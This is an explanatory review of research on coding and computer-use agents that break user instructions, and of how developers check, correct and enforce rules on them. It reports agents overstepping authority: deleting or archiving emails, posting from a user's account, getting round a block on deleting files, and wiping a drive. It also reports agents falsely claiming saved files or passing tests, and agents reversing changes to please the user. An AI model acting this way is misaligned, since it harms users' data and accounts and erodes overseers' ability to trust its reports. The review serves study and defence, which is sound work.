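Breakdowns tend to cluster within a project. After a session with a breakdown, the probability of at least one in the repository's next session was 0.519, compared with 0.336 after a session without one. The same kind of breakdown also tended to recur. If the current session had a failed command, the next session with a breakdown was about four times as likely as usual to have one too. For faulty code, it was 1.6 times as likely. Recurrence makes sense for a command that the developer's terminal doesn't accept, because the terminal will be the same next time.

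The breakdowns could cluster even if the developers' corrections carried over. Some projects are harder than others, some people hold longer sessions, and some complain about things others would let pass. Any of these would make breakdowns more likely both before and after a correction.

Between February 2025 and April 2026, breakdowns fell by about 0.8 per 100 user messages each month on the fitted trend. Faulty code, wrong diagnoses and overreach became smaller shares of all breakdowns, while constraint violations and false reports became larger ones. These larger shares don't necessarily mean that agents broke rules more often, because a type of breakdown can become rarer and still gain share if the others decline faster.

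Tang and colleagues suggest that training explains the change. Developers reward models for output that scores well on some measure, and a computer can easily test whether code runs. It is harder to measure whether an agent followed a user's rule or described its work honestly, so models would improve faster at writing code than at following rules. As evidence, Tang and colleagues note that constraint violations and faulty code appeared in the same session less often than expected by chance, which suggests the two are separate problems.

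The explanation is plausible but can't be tested with these logs. The larger collection doesn't record which model produced a response, and nearly all the labelled responses in SWE-chat come from Anthropic's models. The mix of tools also changed, since most command-line sessions date from late in the period. Those sessions have fewer breakdowns per message, but a larger share of the breakdowns are constraint violations and false reports. When the researchers analysed editors and the command line separately, the shares of both types rose in each, though the increases for false reports weren't statistically significant. They didn't check the overall breakdown rate this way, so some of its fall may reflect the move to command-line tools. Developers may also have begun to give agents more rules, which would have created more opportunities for violations.

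### Tests of whether agents stay within their authority

A controlled test can catch departures that a user would miss. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) opens with a user who asks an agent which emails she could archive or delete. The agent gives her a list, but it has already archived several threads and deleted a few messages. Although these emails turn out to be unimportant, the researchers still count this as a failure because she asked only for suggestions.

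Researchers collected 44 documented cases in which an agent had exceeded its instructions, and made a test task from each. They produced another 242 tasks by varying the setting, the stakes or the pressure on the agent. Each task specifies the instruction, what counts as completing the task, and one or more actions that the user did not authorise. In one task, a user asks for help with a coding error and lets the agent consult an online forum. Posting a reply from the user's account is outside that permission. The test environment doesn't block unauthorised actions, and the agent can always complete the task without them.

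The researchers ran the 286 tasks with four models, each at two levels of reasoning effort and in three harnesses, for 6,864 runs. Agents took an unauthorised action in 19.2% of the runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% for one configuration of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 26.6% for one of Z.ai's GLM 5.3. A model judged the runs and agreed with a human reader on 97 out of 100.

Among runs that completed the task, 19.1% included an unauthorised action, almost the same as the overall rate, so finishing the job was no sign that the agent had stayed within its instructions. The average rate was also similar at low reasoning effort (19.3%) and high (19.1%). In matched tasks, agents overstepped more often under ordinary pressures, which reached them through channels such as files, messages or settings (23.5%), than when someone had planted text to hijack them (17.6%). This may be because models have had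 more training against hijacking, though the test doesn't establish that.

Agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for the rest. The difference remained after the researchers allowed for the model, harness, reasoning effort and type of task. This doesn't prove that asking prevents overstepping, since an agent may be more likely to ask when the limit is fairly obvious. The simulated user also refused every unauthorised action that an agent proposed, whereas a busy person might approve one without reading it properly.

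The 19.2% reported by Zhang and colleagues is best read as a failure rate for situations that have already caused trouble. They built the tasks from known failures, gave the agent some pressure to overstep and removed the controls that might have stopped it. Their statement that a user who delegates five tasks can expect one to go beyond what she authorised is therefore too strong for everyday use. However, they looked only for the unauthorised actions on each task's list, so they may have missed others. They also limited runs to five minutes, and longer jobs could give an agent more chances to exceed its instructions. The 19.2% can't be compared with the 38.33% from the developers' logs, which is a share of breakdowns, not of jobs.

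In September 2026, OpenAI shelved a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after finding in internal tests that it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope, according to a Reuters story published by CNA, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. In CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, described a trade-off between keeping a model within its limits and having it keep working when a task becomes difficult.

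### Incidents that users post on X

People also report such failures in public. In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London research organisation, searched the social network X for posts that shared AI conversations as screenshots or links. Scheming means that an AI system covertly pursues goals its users or developers don't share, but they also counted related behaviour, such as openly ignoring an instruction.

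Researchers collected 3,391,950 posts between October 2025 and March 2026. A language model quickly screened these and kept 183,420. A stronger model then scored the remaining posts from 0 to 9 for evidence of scheming or related behaviour, and 895 scored at least 5. Removing repeated reports of the same event left 698 incidents. Most (516) scored exactly 5, which means the evidence was incomplete, the behaviour was minor, or there was some doubt about the report. Screenshots can also be fake, and the researchers generally didn't contact the people who had posted them.

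Many of the incidents resemble the breakdowns in the developers' logs. One agent, blocked from deleting files, found another way to delete them. Another sent code to a project's live repository despite being told not to without permission. A third twice told its user that it had saved files when it hadn't, and the user lost them when the software compacted the conversation. The collection also includes an agent that deleted or archived hundreds of emails while its user was telling it to stop.

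Incidents rose from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last, a factor of 4.9. Over the same period, posts that passed the quick screening rose by a factor of 1.7, and negative posts about AI in general by a factor of 1.3. More talk about AI is therefore unlikely to explain the whole increase.

The rise in reports still doesn't show that agents were failing more often. The expected number of reports is the number of jobs people give to agents, multiplied by the chance that a job goes wrong in this way and by the chance that someone notices, posts the evidence and uses words that the search picks up. The failure rate is only the second of these, and it can't be worked out from a count of posts without the other two. If people used agents twice as much and became two and a half times as likely to post about a failure, reports would rise fivefold with no change in the failure rate. Shaffer Shane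 and colleagues acknowledge that greater use or more reporting could account for the rise.

The count has since grown to more than 1,600 "loss-of-control" incidents so far in 2026, most of them posted by software developers (Eastern Eye, 2026). The centre's observatory, which keeps the count, considers it an underestimate because it includes only incidents that someone has noticed and published. That is very likely true, but the count doesn't show whether the failure rate is rising or falling.

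Posts are more useful for identifying possible failures, especially those too rare to appear often in a sample of sessions. In one incident, a user told Google's coding tool Antigravity to clear the cache, a store of temporary files. The tool ran a delete command on the whole drive instead of a single project folder, without asking for confirmation, and erased years of photographs and client work.

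## The work of checking and correcting

An agent's mistake rarely wipes a whole drive, and more often takes the user time to notice and fix. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) records much of this work in real sessions between developers and coding agents. Developers contribute by installing Entire, an open-source tool that saves each session and links it to the resulting commits (sets of changes saved to a project's history). The September 2026 version holds almost 18,000 sessions and about 229,000 user prompts from 707 repositories.

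All the developers are volunteers who work in public and adopted a new tool early. About 16% of the sessions come from Entire's own repository. The collection contains no private company code, on which agents may do better or worse. Baumann and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply elsewhere.

### How often developers push back

In sessions with Claude Code, developers pushed back after about 46% of turns and interrupted 4.5%, for a total of 50.2%. Claude Code stopped to ask a question in only about 3% of turns. The figures in the first release, in April, were rather different.

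| | April 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions | almost 6,000 | almost 18,000 |
| User prompts | 63,000 | 229,000 |
| Repositories | 205 | 707 |
| Sessions that used Claude Code | 85% | 68.8% |
| Claude Code turns followed by pushback | 39% | 46% |
| Claude Code turns that the user interrupted | 5% | 4.5% |
| Claude Code turns with a question to the user | 1.4% | 3% |
| Agent-written lines that reached a commit | 44.3% | 59.4% |

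Within the September data, the pushback rate stayed fairly level from January onwards, so its rise between releases more likely comes from the added repositories or changes in labelling than from developers becoming harder to please. The larger share of code that reached a commit may be real progress, but the mix of agents and projects also changed.

Pushback includes corrections, rejections and reports of failure. One developer corrected an agent that had overlooked a data field it could have used. Another reversed the agent's commit and asked for a completely different approach. In a third session, the agent reported that its fix had worked, and the developer replied with a screenshot of the feature still broken.

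Some pushback is ordinary refinement. The researchers told the language model that labelled the messages to count a change of requirements partway through a task as a correction. One of their examples is "on second thought, skip the tests", which a developer might well send to an agent that had done everything right. A request to make a button blue, by contrast, counts as routine work. The difference between the two is small, and *Programming by Chat* found that many developers look at a result and then decide what they want next.

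The labels also contain errors. On 100 messages that two researchers had labelled, the model agreed with them 79 times about whether a message was pushback. The researchers, working separately, had agreed with each other on 94% of messages. If all 21 errors were false alarms, and the same share held throughout the data, the true rate would be about 25% instead of 46%. If all were misses, it would be about 67%. The errors probably cancel out to some extent, but the 46% figure is still rough. It also varies by task, reaching 74% in work on the visible parts of websites and apps, perhaps because a developer can see at a glance that a screen looks wrong.

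Tang and colleagues found only 0.051 breakdowns per turn in command-line sessions, about a ninth of this pushback rate, even though most of those sessions came from SWE-chat. The rates differ mainly because Tang and colleagues counted episodes, whereas Baumann and colleagues counted messages. If a developer writes "the menu is still broken", then "same error", then "no, the other menu", those are three pushbacks but probably one breakdown. If the developer then writes "actually, leave the menu out", that is a fourth pushback but not a breakdown, because the agent hasn't departed from anything the developer had said.

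Tang's team also filtered out almost half of their candidates. If the filter removed the same share on the command line as elsewhere, the unfiltered rate would have been about 0.095 per turn, so filtering would account for a factor of about two in the gap. The rest must come mostly from grouping messages into episodes and from the looser definition of pushback. The breakdown rate better measures how often agents visibly fail, but the pushback rate is closer to how often people have to step in and redirect them, so it is more useful for estimating effort.

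### Precise corrections and early interruptions

Baumann and colleagues also sorted whole sessions by how the user behaved. The most common type was the "expert nitpicker", who keeps the same goal throughout and precisely corrects how the agent pursues it. Vague requesters give broad instructions and leave the decisions to the agent, while mind changers alter the goal partway through. Even among sessions in which the agent wrote practically all the committed code, nitpickers accounted for 47% in the April release.

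The researchers probably overcounted this type somewhat, because they told the classifier to choose "expert nitpicker" over "other" for any user with specific technical demands, even one who rarely corrected anything. The classifier's labels matched the researchers' own in 69% of test sessions. Still, nitpickers differ from users who can't decide what they want. They keep one goal and correct the details, so stating the goal more clearly wouldn't remove most of their messages.

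Interruptions are much rarer than pushback. In 14.7% of interrupted turns, the agent's last action was to finish a plan and move on to carrying it out, a step that makes up just 0.1% of all agent actions. A developer who objects at that point has only a plan to read and no changes to undo. Other interruptions stop work that has already gone wrong. One developer asked for an update to a project's README, the file that introduces it, but the agent began running installation commands. The developer stopped it and repeated the original request word for word.

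### How much of the agent's work developers keep

Developers also correct an agent by throwing away its work. To measure this, Baumann and colleagues replayed every edit the agent had made and compared the result with what the developer committed. In the September version, 59.4% of the lines that agents wrote were committed. The rest includes lines that the agent later replaced and lines that the developer changed or deleted. In April, lines the developer deleted were the largest part of the loss, at 42.2% of everything the agents had written.

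A deleted line isn't necessarily a mistake, since an agent may write a temporary script to test something. But few of the deletions were code the developer had moved. The researchers examined 100 by hand, and in 92 cases nothing like the deleted code appeared in the commit. The survival figure is probably too high in one respect, because Entire saves a session with a commit. If a developer gives up on the agent's work altogether, the session may never enter the collection.

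It is also hard to tell whether developers kept code because it was good or because they hadn't looked closely. The April release split sessions by who wrote the committed code. In "vibe coding", the agent wrote at least 99% of it, and 59.0% of the agent's lines survived. In collaborative sessions, where the developer and the agent both wrote code, 38.2% survived. Baumann and colleagues say the higher figure could mean better-aimed work or less scrutiny. An automated security scan found 0.76 new weaknesses per 1,000 lines in vibe-coded commits and 0.14 in collaborative ones. This gives some support to the idea that vibe coders checked less, although their commits also fixed more existing weaknesses.

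Vibe coding didn't save developers much prompting either, since they typed more prompt characters per 100 committed lines in these sessions than in collaborative ones. But the comparison favors collaborative sessions, because it counts the lines developers wrote by hand as output and ignores the work of typing them. Collaborative sessions can therefore appear to need less prompting per line even when the whole job took more effort.

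In April, the median session time per 100 committed lines was 12.6 minutes in vibe coding and 4.8 minutes in collaborative sessions. Careful checking is the work these times are most likely to miss, because the researchers left out any pause of more than two minutes in which neither the developer nor the agent did anything. If a developer reads a long change for five minutes without touching the keyboard, the calculation leaves out those five minutes.

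### Watching the agent and reading its changes

Finding out what people do between logged events requires watching them. In *Sharp Tools*, Kumar, Bajpai and colleagues (2025) observed 19 Microsoft developers using Cursor's agent on 33 open issues, such as bug reports and feature requests, in projects they had worked on before. The developers thought aloud during video calls of about an hour while the researchers recorded their screens.

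When the agent changed code, participants followed its steps live in 95% of cases. In 67% of these cases they then read the diff, which shows the lines the agent added, changed or removed. They read the agent's explanation in only 31%. For 23% of all prompts, watching the agent was their only check.

Cursor lets people do other work while the agent runs, but participants mostly spent that time supervising it. One who did other work had to reject the agent's changes because it had duplicated part of the fix. Another waited so that the diff would stay clear. A third could see that the agent was no longer doing anything useful but waited for it to finish, afraid of what it might break.

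Participants usually repaired the agent's work instead of discarding it. In 52% of their prompts for code, they asked the agent to refine an earlier change. They rejected changes outright only 10% of the time and stopped the agent early in 11% of prompts. One participant thought repeated requests for fixes could waste time, and that it might be better to explain the task more fully or go back to an earlier point. Developers also ran or debugged the code themselves in 21 of the 33 issues.

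A correction can leave the developer with more to check if the agent accepts it too readily. One participant complained that the agent would reverse a change as soon as anyone called it wrong, which made its original reasons hard to believe. If the agent will agree with either view, the developer can't use its agreement to judge which is right. Another participant avoided this by asking questions, such as whether a change had any negative consequences. The agent then found related problems in the code that the participant hadn't known about.

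Using more prompts was associated with better results. Participants who divided an issue into steps used an average of 11.0 prompts and resolved 83% of their issues, while those who handed over the whole issue at once used an average of 7.0 and resolved 38%. Participants chose their own issues and methods, and the groups were small, so the difference may be partly due to the tasks or the people. Still, it is a good reason not to treat every extra prompt as waste, because some prompts steer a job that would otherwise fail.

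People probably watch an agent more closely when a researcher is watching them, and most participants were new to Cursor. The few who already knew it followed code changes just as often (95%) and read almost as many diffs (66%). The main difference was that they skipped more of the explanations. The agent ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from well over a year ago, so developers may need to make fewer repairs now. Kumar and colleagues reported how often people checked the agent's work, but didn't analyse how long each activity took because thinking aloud affects timing.

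### Counting messages as effort

Since few logs record reading time, researchers sometimes count messages instead. Kim, Wu and Kim (2026), in *SWE-WhatIf*, use this count to score coding agents. They take a recorded session and repeat the job with a new agent and a simulated user, a language model that pursues what the original user wanted and objects where that person probably would. Each agent's score is

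*s* × (*m* + 1) / (*n* + 1)

where *s* is the percentage of the user's goals that the agent met, *m* is the number of messages the real user sent after the opening request, and *n* is the number the simulated user sent. Suppose the real user sent five and the new agent meets 80% of the goals. It scores 80 if the simulated user also sends five messages, 60 if it sends seven and 120 if it sends three.

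The adjustment can distinguish between agents with similar success rates. Over 58 tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 met 65.3% of the goals and Claude Sonnet 5.5 met 65.1%, but Opus needed slightly fewer messages (6.4 on average against 6.7) and scored 81.6 against 78.0. On tasks that began with a detailed request, OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol met slightly fewer goals than Sonnet but needed 7.4 messages instead of 8.4, and scored 78.1 against Sonnet's 65.8.

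One test by Kim and colleagues suggests how much effort better behaviour would save. They listed the actions that real users had objected to in 89 sessions, then replayed each session with one agent told to repeat those actions and another told to avoid them. The second agent needed fewer messages in only 43% of tasks, which seems low given that it had been warned what would annoy the user. Some of the shortfall comes from the simulation, because in about half of the replays the simulated user asked for extra work that the real user never wanted. But many of a user's messages are also new requests, which would be needed even if the agent made no mistakes.

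A message count only approximates the effort of writing and reading. "Continue" counts the same as a page of corrections, and someone who reads for an hour before approving the work has sent only one message. The simulated user also reads every action and result, whereas a real user may skim. Kim and colleagues acknowledge both limitations.

They also ran a study in which 16 people replayed part of their own sessions with three agents. After reading the replays, 14 ranked the agents differently than they had predicted. The most common conclusion, reached by 12 people, was that a smaller, cheaper model would have been enough. This suggests that people are often wrong about which agent suits their work, but the study didn't measure how much effort they put into checking it.

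### Checking outside software

Developers have unusually good tools for checking. A diff shows what changed, they can rerun tests with little effort, and the project's history makes many mistakes easy to reverse. The woman with the household papers had none of these. To find the missing lease, she had to know what should have been in the folder, or ask the agent for a list of what it had deleted and trust the list. If an agent sends a message to the wrong person, the user can't correct that by editing a file.

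In Zheng and colleagues' experiment, people spent a little over a minute on each recommendation for a smart lock or flat and still accepted nearly half of the faulty ones. They had a list of requirements to check each recommendation against, and the assistant had not yet acted on anything. Checking a week of bookings or a folder of letters from ten years could take far longer, and people might not catch more errors.

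### When a check is worth making

A simple model, with numbers invented for illustration, relates the time users spend checking and correcting an agent to the harm from violations they miss. Let *r* be the minutes it takes to check one action, *v* the chance that the action breaks an instruction, *c* the minutes it takes to correct a violation, and *h* the harm from a violation the user misses, also measured in minutes.

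If the user checks, she always pays for the check and sometimes for a correction, so the average cost is *r* + *vc*. If she doesn't check, the average cost is *vh*. Checking is cheaper when *r* + *vc* is less than *vh*, which means

*v* > *r* / (*h* − *c*)

provided that a missed violation costs more than a correction. If it doesn't, checking never pays.

Suppose a check takes one minute, a correction takes two, and a missed violation wastes twelve. The threshold is then 1 / (12 − 2), or 0.10.

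| Chance of a violation | Average cost with a check (minutes) | Average cost without a check (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 1.9 | 5.4 |
| 0.30 | 1.6 | 3.6 |
| 0.10 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 0.05 | 1.1 | 0.6 |

Cutting violations from 0.45 to 0.30 removes a third of them, but the time a checked action takes the user falls only from 1.9 minutes to 1.6, because she still has to check every action even though she makes fewer corrections. A fall from 0.10 to 0.05 saves 0.6 minutes, twice as much, because she can stop checking. So a user might feel that an agent takes nearly as much of her time as before, even after it has improved a good deal.

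Making the check quicker can save more time than making the agent better at following instructions. If the agent showed its changes clearly enough that a check took ten seconds, the time spent checking and correcting at a violation rate of 0.45 would drop from 1.9 minutes to about 1.1. That saves more time than removing a third of the violations, and it doesn't require the agent to follow instructions any better.

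The threshold also depends heavily on the harm. If losing the lease would take up ten hours of the woman's time, checking for deletions is worthwhile whenever the chance of a violation is above about one in 600. A letter in the wrong year's folder might take up two minutes of her time whenever she happens to find it, and fixing it now would take at least as long, so checking the dates wouldn't be worthwhile.

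The starting rate of 0.45 is close to SWE-chat's pushback rate, but the two shouldn't be treated as interchangeable, because much pushback has nothing to do with a broken instruction. Tang's sessions had only a few visible constraint violations per 100 messages. That rate would fall below the 0.10 threshold, but it leaves out violations that nobody noticed, and users also check for faulty code and misunderstandings.

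The model's most doubtful assumption is that a check catches every violation. If it catches only a share *d*, the threshold becomes *r* / [*d*(*h* − *c*)]. Zheng's participants caught roughly half, and at that rate the threshold doubles to 0.20. A poor check is therefore worth making less often, which is an uncomfortable result when the harm is serious. It is usually more sensible to improve the check, for example by asking for a list of deletions, than to give it up.

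The model also assumes that a correction works the first time. In one SWE-chat session, the agent kept changing the wrong setting for an animation no matter how often the developer corrected it. If each correction works only half the time, and the user has to check again after each one, fixing a violation takes an average of six minutes instead of two. At a violation rate of 0.45, the average time the user spends on a checked action then rises from 1.9 minutes to 3.7.

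Real users don't know *v* either. They have to estimate it from what they find, so someone who stops checking gets little warning if the agent gets worse. Checking a few actions occasionally would keep the estimate roughly up to date with modest effort. Finally, the model treats every action as separate, so two minutes of correction repair only one mistake. If the agent turned the correction into a rule and followed it, the same two minutes would also make later violations less likely.

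## Whether a correction changes later behaviour

A correction saves the user work later only if the agent follows it in later jobs. Suppose a developer writes, "You left debug files again. Clean them before stopping." The agent had created the files for a test and no longer needed them. For the next job to end with a clean folder, the software around the agent has to identify the complaint as a lasting instruction, determine where it applies, reconcile it with the developer's older rules, store it, and retrieve it at the right time. The agent then has to follow it, and a person or a program has to check that it did.

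In *TellOnce*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026) describe a system that attempts all of this by adding a layer of software around an existing coding agent, without changing the model's weights. They also tested most of the steps separately, which helps to show where a correction can get lost.

### Turning a complaint into a stored rule

The developer doesn't say how long the correction should apply, although "again" is a good clue. TellOnce first checks each message in isolation and treats doubtful cases as possible corrections. A language model then uses the recent conversation to work out what the message refers to, and it must support any new rule with the user's own words. It shouldn't make a rule out of an ordinary request ("refactor this file") or a limit meant for one task ("for this refactor only, add no dependencies").

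In a test with 192 instructions, the system accepted 113 of the 120 that were meant to last and rejected all 48 that applied to only one task. The other 24 didn't make clear when they applied, and the system correctly held off on all of them. Claude Haiku 4.5, doing the same job, held off on only 18. Zhou and colleagues worded the instructions so that each had a definite right answer, but real complaints are often less explicit.

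The system next has to set the rule's scope. If the scope is too narrow, the developer has to repeat herself in the next project. Making it too broad can be worse. She meant only files that the agent had created during the job, perhaps with an exception for logs she was still reading. An agent that applied her rule too loosely to a folder of household papers might throw out apparent duplicates, including a signed lease. For 105 of the 120 lasting instructions, two judges agreed that the stored rule kept the instruction's behaviour, scope and trigger.

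The new rule may also conflict with an old one. If the developer has told the agent to ask before deleting anything, deleting its scratch files without asking breaks that rule, but asking about every one would be tedious. She probably wants an exception for files the agent made. TellOnce compares each correction with the existing rules and can revise, replace or add to them. It drops an old requirement only if the user explicitly withdraws it, so "be detailed this time" doesn't remove a lasting preference for short answers. In 16 cases from three users' logs, it chose the right kind of update in 15, but chose both the right kind of update and the right rule to update in only 13. Most of the errors came from rules that were similar to one another.

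What a system can do with a rule later depends on how it stores the rule. Mem0, a general memory system, extracts information from past conversations and looks up whatever seems relevant to the current task. It might record that the user prefers debug files to be deleted before a coding task ends. TellOnce also records when the rule applies and what to inspect, which in this case is the folder as the agent leaves it. It then tries to create a check for the rule. An ordinary program can check a word limit, but a rule that needs judgement requires a language model. TellOnce tries each check on three to nine invented cases, and a second model call labels the same cases without seeing the expected answers. If the labels or results disagree, the system revises the check up to three times. If that fails, it drops the check and keeps the rule as advice, provided the rule's meaning is clear.

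Many rules can't be turned into checks. Of 31 rules in one test, 19 couldn't be judged reliably from what the software could observe, and the system rightly declined to write checks for them. Only 8 of the other 12 got a check that passed all its cases. So about three quarters of the rules in that set would have remained advice.

Retrieval gets harder as rules accumulate. TellOnce selected 93.3% of the rules relevant to a task when its library held 47 rules, but 80.0% when it held 497, and about 30% of its selections from the larger library were irrelevant. So the more often a user corrects an agent, the more likely the agent is to miss any one correction when it is relevant.

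Errors at these steps compound. If they were independent and every correction involved an older rule, a lasting correction would reach the agent in the right form about two thirds of the time (0.88 × 0.81 × 0.93), even with a small library. This figure is rough because the tests used different cases and many corrections don't involve an older rule. It also doesn't account for whether the agent then follows the rule.

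### Having the rule and following it

Zhou and colleagues tested that last step with logs from a single user who worked with coding agents daily for about two months. From 32 long transcripts, they extracted 142 cases in which the user corrected an agent. They turned 19 of these into test tasks with 29 preferences to check, and removed the preferences from the prompts. They built the stores of rules and memories from the other 123 cases, then ran six models under five conditions.

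| What the agent had to work with | Preferences followed |
|---|---|
| No rules | 31.6% |
| Up to five memories retrieved by Mem0 | 42.5% |
| All 29 rules, in plain text | 55.0% |
| Only the rules relevant to the task, in plain text | 54.0% |
| The relevant rules with explicit scope, checked during the work | 70.1% |

Zhou and colleagues use the term "access-compliance gap" for the difference between having a past correction available and acting on it. The gap is clearest in the third row, where the agents failed to follow 45% of the applicable preferences even though every rule was in the text the model received. Cutting the list down to the relevant rules made practically no difference, so the list's length was probably not the main problem. Mem0's result is weaker evidence for the gap. The five memories it retrieved may not have included the right one, so some of its failures were presumably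 failures of access.

The agents sometimes acknowledged a correction or repeated the rule in their plans, then finished without following it. At other times they put completing the task ahead of the preference. *Unfinished-Bench* (2026), a test of rule violations in simulated workplaces, also found that almost none happened because the agent didn't know the rule. In 99.1% of 1,016 violations, the agent had opened text that contained it. In the developers' logs, too, the agent had clearly received the instructions behind most of the constraints it broke. The same kinds of breakdown tended to recur in later sessions.

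The diagnostic is small, and Zhou and colleagues built it by hand to motivate their own system. They chose preferences that the user had needed to repeat, which are probably harder for agents to follow, so 55% shouldn't be taken as a general rate of compliance. The rules in the last row were more structured than those in the row above, and a checker applied them, so the 16-point gain can't be credited to checking alone. But the test does show that an agent can be given a rule and still break it.

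### Checking the agent while it works

During a job, TellOnce gives the agent the selected rules with a reminder that the user's current instructions take precedence. It can then run checks before an action, after the agent produces a file, and before the final reply reaches the user. In the debug-file case, the useful check runs at the end and inspects the folder itself, because an agent that falsely reported cleaning up would pass a check of the reply alone.

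When a check finds a violation, the software can block an action before it happens or send the agent back to revise its work, but it can't undo a completed action. It allows up to three revisions per user message, then delivers the result and records any remaining violations. The agent can appeal a judgement once by supplying evidence, and another model call decides the appeal. If the checker lacks the evidence to decide, it returns "unknown", which doesn't count as compliance but doesn't delay delivery. In a separate test on 48 pieces of work, the model-based checker made three mistakes.

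Zhou and colleagues then tested the whole system on ClawArena, a set of multi-step tasks in changing workspaces, and on travel-planning tasks from another benchmark, MemoryArena. Three simulated users, each with a hidden list of preferences, corrected the agents during a learning period. After that, the researchers froze the stored rules and gave the agents new tasks with no further corrections. An answer counted as a violation if it broke at least one preference that applied.

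With OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on ClawArena, the share of answers that broke a user's preference was 100.0% without memory, 93.0% with Mem0, 81.5% with PGMem and 39.2% with TellOnce. *PGMem* (2026) introduces a memory system that records which conversations support each trait it attributes to a user, and drops traits that later conversations contradict. TellOnce had the lowest violation rate in all six combinations of model and benchmark, and task scores were mostly similar across systems. On travel planning with Sol, however, its rate was 12.6% against PGMem's 15.6%, a difference smaller than the variation among the three simulated users. With Claude Haiku 4.5 on ClawArena, TellOnce's violation rate was still 68.8%.

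When Sol received TellOnce's whole rule library as plain text, with no checks, violations on ClawArena fell from 100.0% to 58.7%. Selecting only the relevant rules lowered violations to 55.5%, and adding checks and revision lowered them to 39.2%. About two thirds of the improvement came from giving Sol well-written rules as text, and about a quarter came from checks and revision. For a user without such a system, writing a correction down clearly is a good first step, but the agent will often still ignore it.

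The simulated users are a serious limitation. When Zhou and colleagues compared their simulator with five real researchers, it was good at deciding when to object, but its message matched the preference behind the real correction in only about two thirds of cases. The same model, GPT-6 Luna, also played the users, scored the violations and ran TellOnce's checks. The scorer wasn't given the method behind each answer, but if it and the checker misread a preference in the same way, TellOnce would look better than it was. TellOnce also used extra computation, and the researchers didn't give the other methods an equal amount. Independent tests with real users could well find a smaller advantage.

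### Rules in instruction files

Most developers who want a correction to last write it in an instruction file, such as CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, which many agents read. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) points out that nothing in the file confirms that the agent followed it, so developers may not notice when the agent misses a rule.

Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026), in *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, collected 621 versions of such files and 6,541 commits that agents had made in 268 repositories, then wrote scripts to test whether the commits complied with individual instructions. Agents complied more often than not, but they tended to follow a given instruction either consistently or essentially never. This split varied with the kind of instruction and the agent. If this pattern holds, a developer could find out after a few jobs whether a rule works, and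 enforce one that doesn't by a stronger method.

The scripts cover only instructions that leave evidence in a commit, so they usually can't check whether an agent deleted debug files before committing. When a commit does follow an instruction, that doesn't prove the file caused it, since the agents in Zhou's diagnostic satisfied 31.6% of the preferences without seeing any rules.

Other researchers have measured whether context files help agents finish their tasks. Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, tested four pairings of agent and model on 138 tasks from projects whose developers had written a file. The developers' files raised the share of tasks solved by 2.4 percentage points, which was not statistically significant, and raised the cost by up to 19%. Files that the agents wrote for themselves raised the cost by 20% to 23% and didn't help. *Do Context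 Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) tested two agents and also found no improvement in correctness, apparently because the agents lacked the programming skill for the hard tasks rather than knowledge of the project.

The evidence on cost conflicts. According to Voria and colleagues, *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files* (2026) ran the same tasks with and without a file and found that agents with the file took 28.6% less time and processed 16.6% less text. The effect may depend on the file's instructions, since telling an agent to run more tests costs money, while directing it to the right command can save some.

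The files still affected how agents worked. In the experiments by Gloaguen and colleagues, agents used the package manager uv an average of 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and fewer than 0.01 times when it didn't. A correction can change how an agent works without changing how many tasks it completes, which is a success if the user just wants the agent to use uv.

An instruction file can also do harm if its rules conflict. Dhuri (2026), in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, gave four coding agents a one-page file that told them to do exactly what the task asked, but also to add a safeguard against carrying out the same request twice. When a task didn't ask for the safeguard, three agents followed the task, but the fourth, OpenAI's Codex CLI, followed the rule. The share of hidden tests Codex passed fell from 99.0% to 67.7%. In 11 of its 36 steps, it reported that the work was complete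 and all tests passed, when it had passed its own tests but fewer than half of the hidden ones. Dhuri ran each combination once and didn't plan the conflict, so nobody knows how often Codex would read the file that way. The result is still a reason to compare a new correction with the old ones before adding it to a file.

### Making the agent prove that it followed a rule

Developers often add new rules to the bottom of the list without tidying the old ones. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ZORO*, interviewed ten experienced programmers who said they did this and couldn't tell which rules worked. The researchers built Zoro, a plugin that attaches relevant rules to each step of the agent's plan. If the developer marks a rule as strict, the agent must submit evidence that it followed the rule before it can mark the step complete, and she can also require a test. She can comment on the evidence,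 and at the end Zoro proposes clearer rules for her to accept or edit.

Ma and colleagues compared four conditions on nine programming tasks, with one run each, and two software engineers graded the results. Agents followed 51% of the rules when the rules were in an ordinary file, 68% when Zoro worked them into the plan, and 80% when it also required proof. The gain was largest for rules about how the agent should work, such as asking before a destructive action. Compliance with these rose from 35% to 87%, while compliance with rules about the code itself rose from 59% to 75%. An agent can copy a naming style from existing code, but the code has no examples of when to ask or whether to clean up.

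The full system used about four times as much text as ordinary prompting. In a study with 12 experienced users, five reported a greater mental load, partly because of all the text. However, the reviewing seemed to help. Participants refined 13 rules that the agent had applied wrongly in a first task, and the agent applied 12 of them correctly in the second.

Zoro keeps a strict step open until the agent submits evidence, but it can't guarantee that the evidence is good, because the agent supplies it and agents do misreport their own work. Zoro also seems to depend on developers choosing and refining the rules. In Zhou's test, it had to learn preferences from simulated corrections with no developer reviewing anything, and GPT-5.6 Sol with Zoro broke a preference in 100.0% of ClawArena answers, the same rate as with no memory. Ma and colleagues didn't build Zoro for that task, so the comparison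 is little evidence of how well it works with a developer's own rules.

### Rules enforced outside the model

Dhuri tested a control that doesn't depend on the model's compliance. He placed a gate, a filter with no model in it, between the agents and a mock online service to block and log forbidden requests. Agents behind the gate tried to cross a forbidden boundary in 5 of 90 steps, and the gate blocked every such request. Without the gate, a forbidden request reached the service in 7 of 45 comparable runs.

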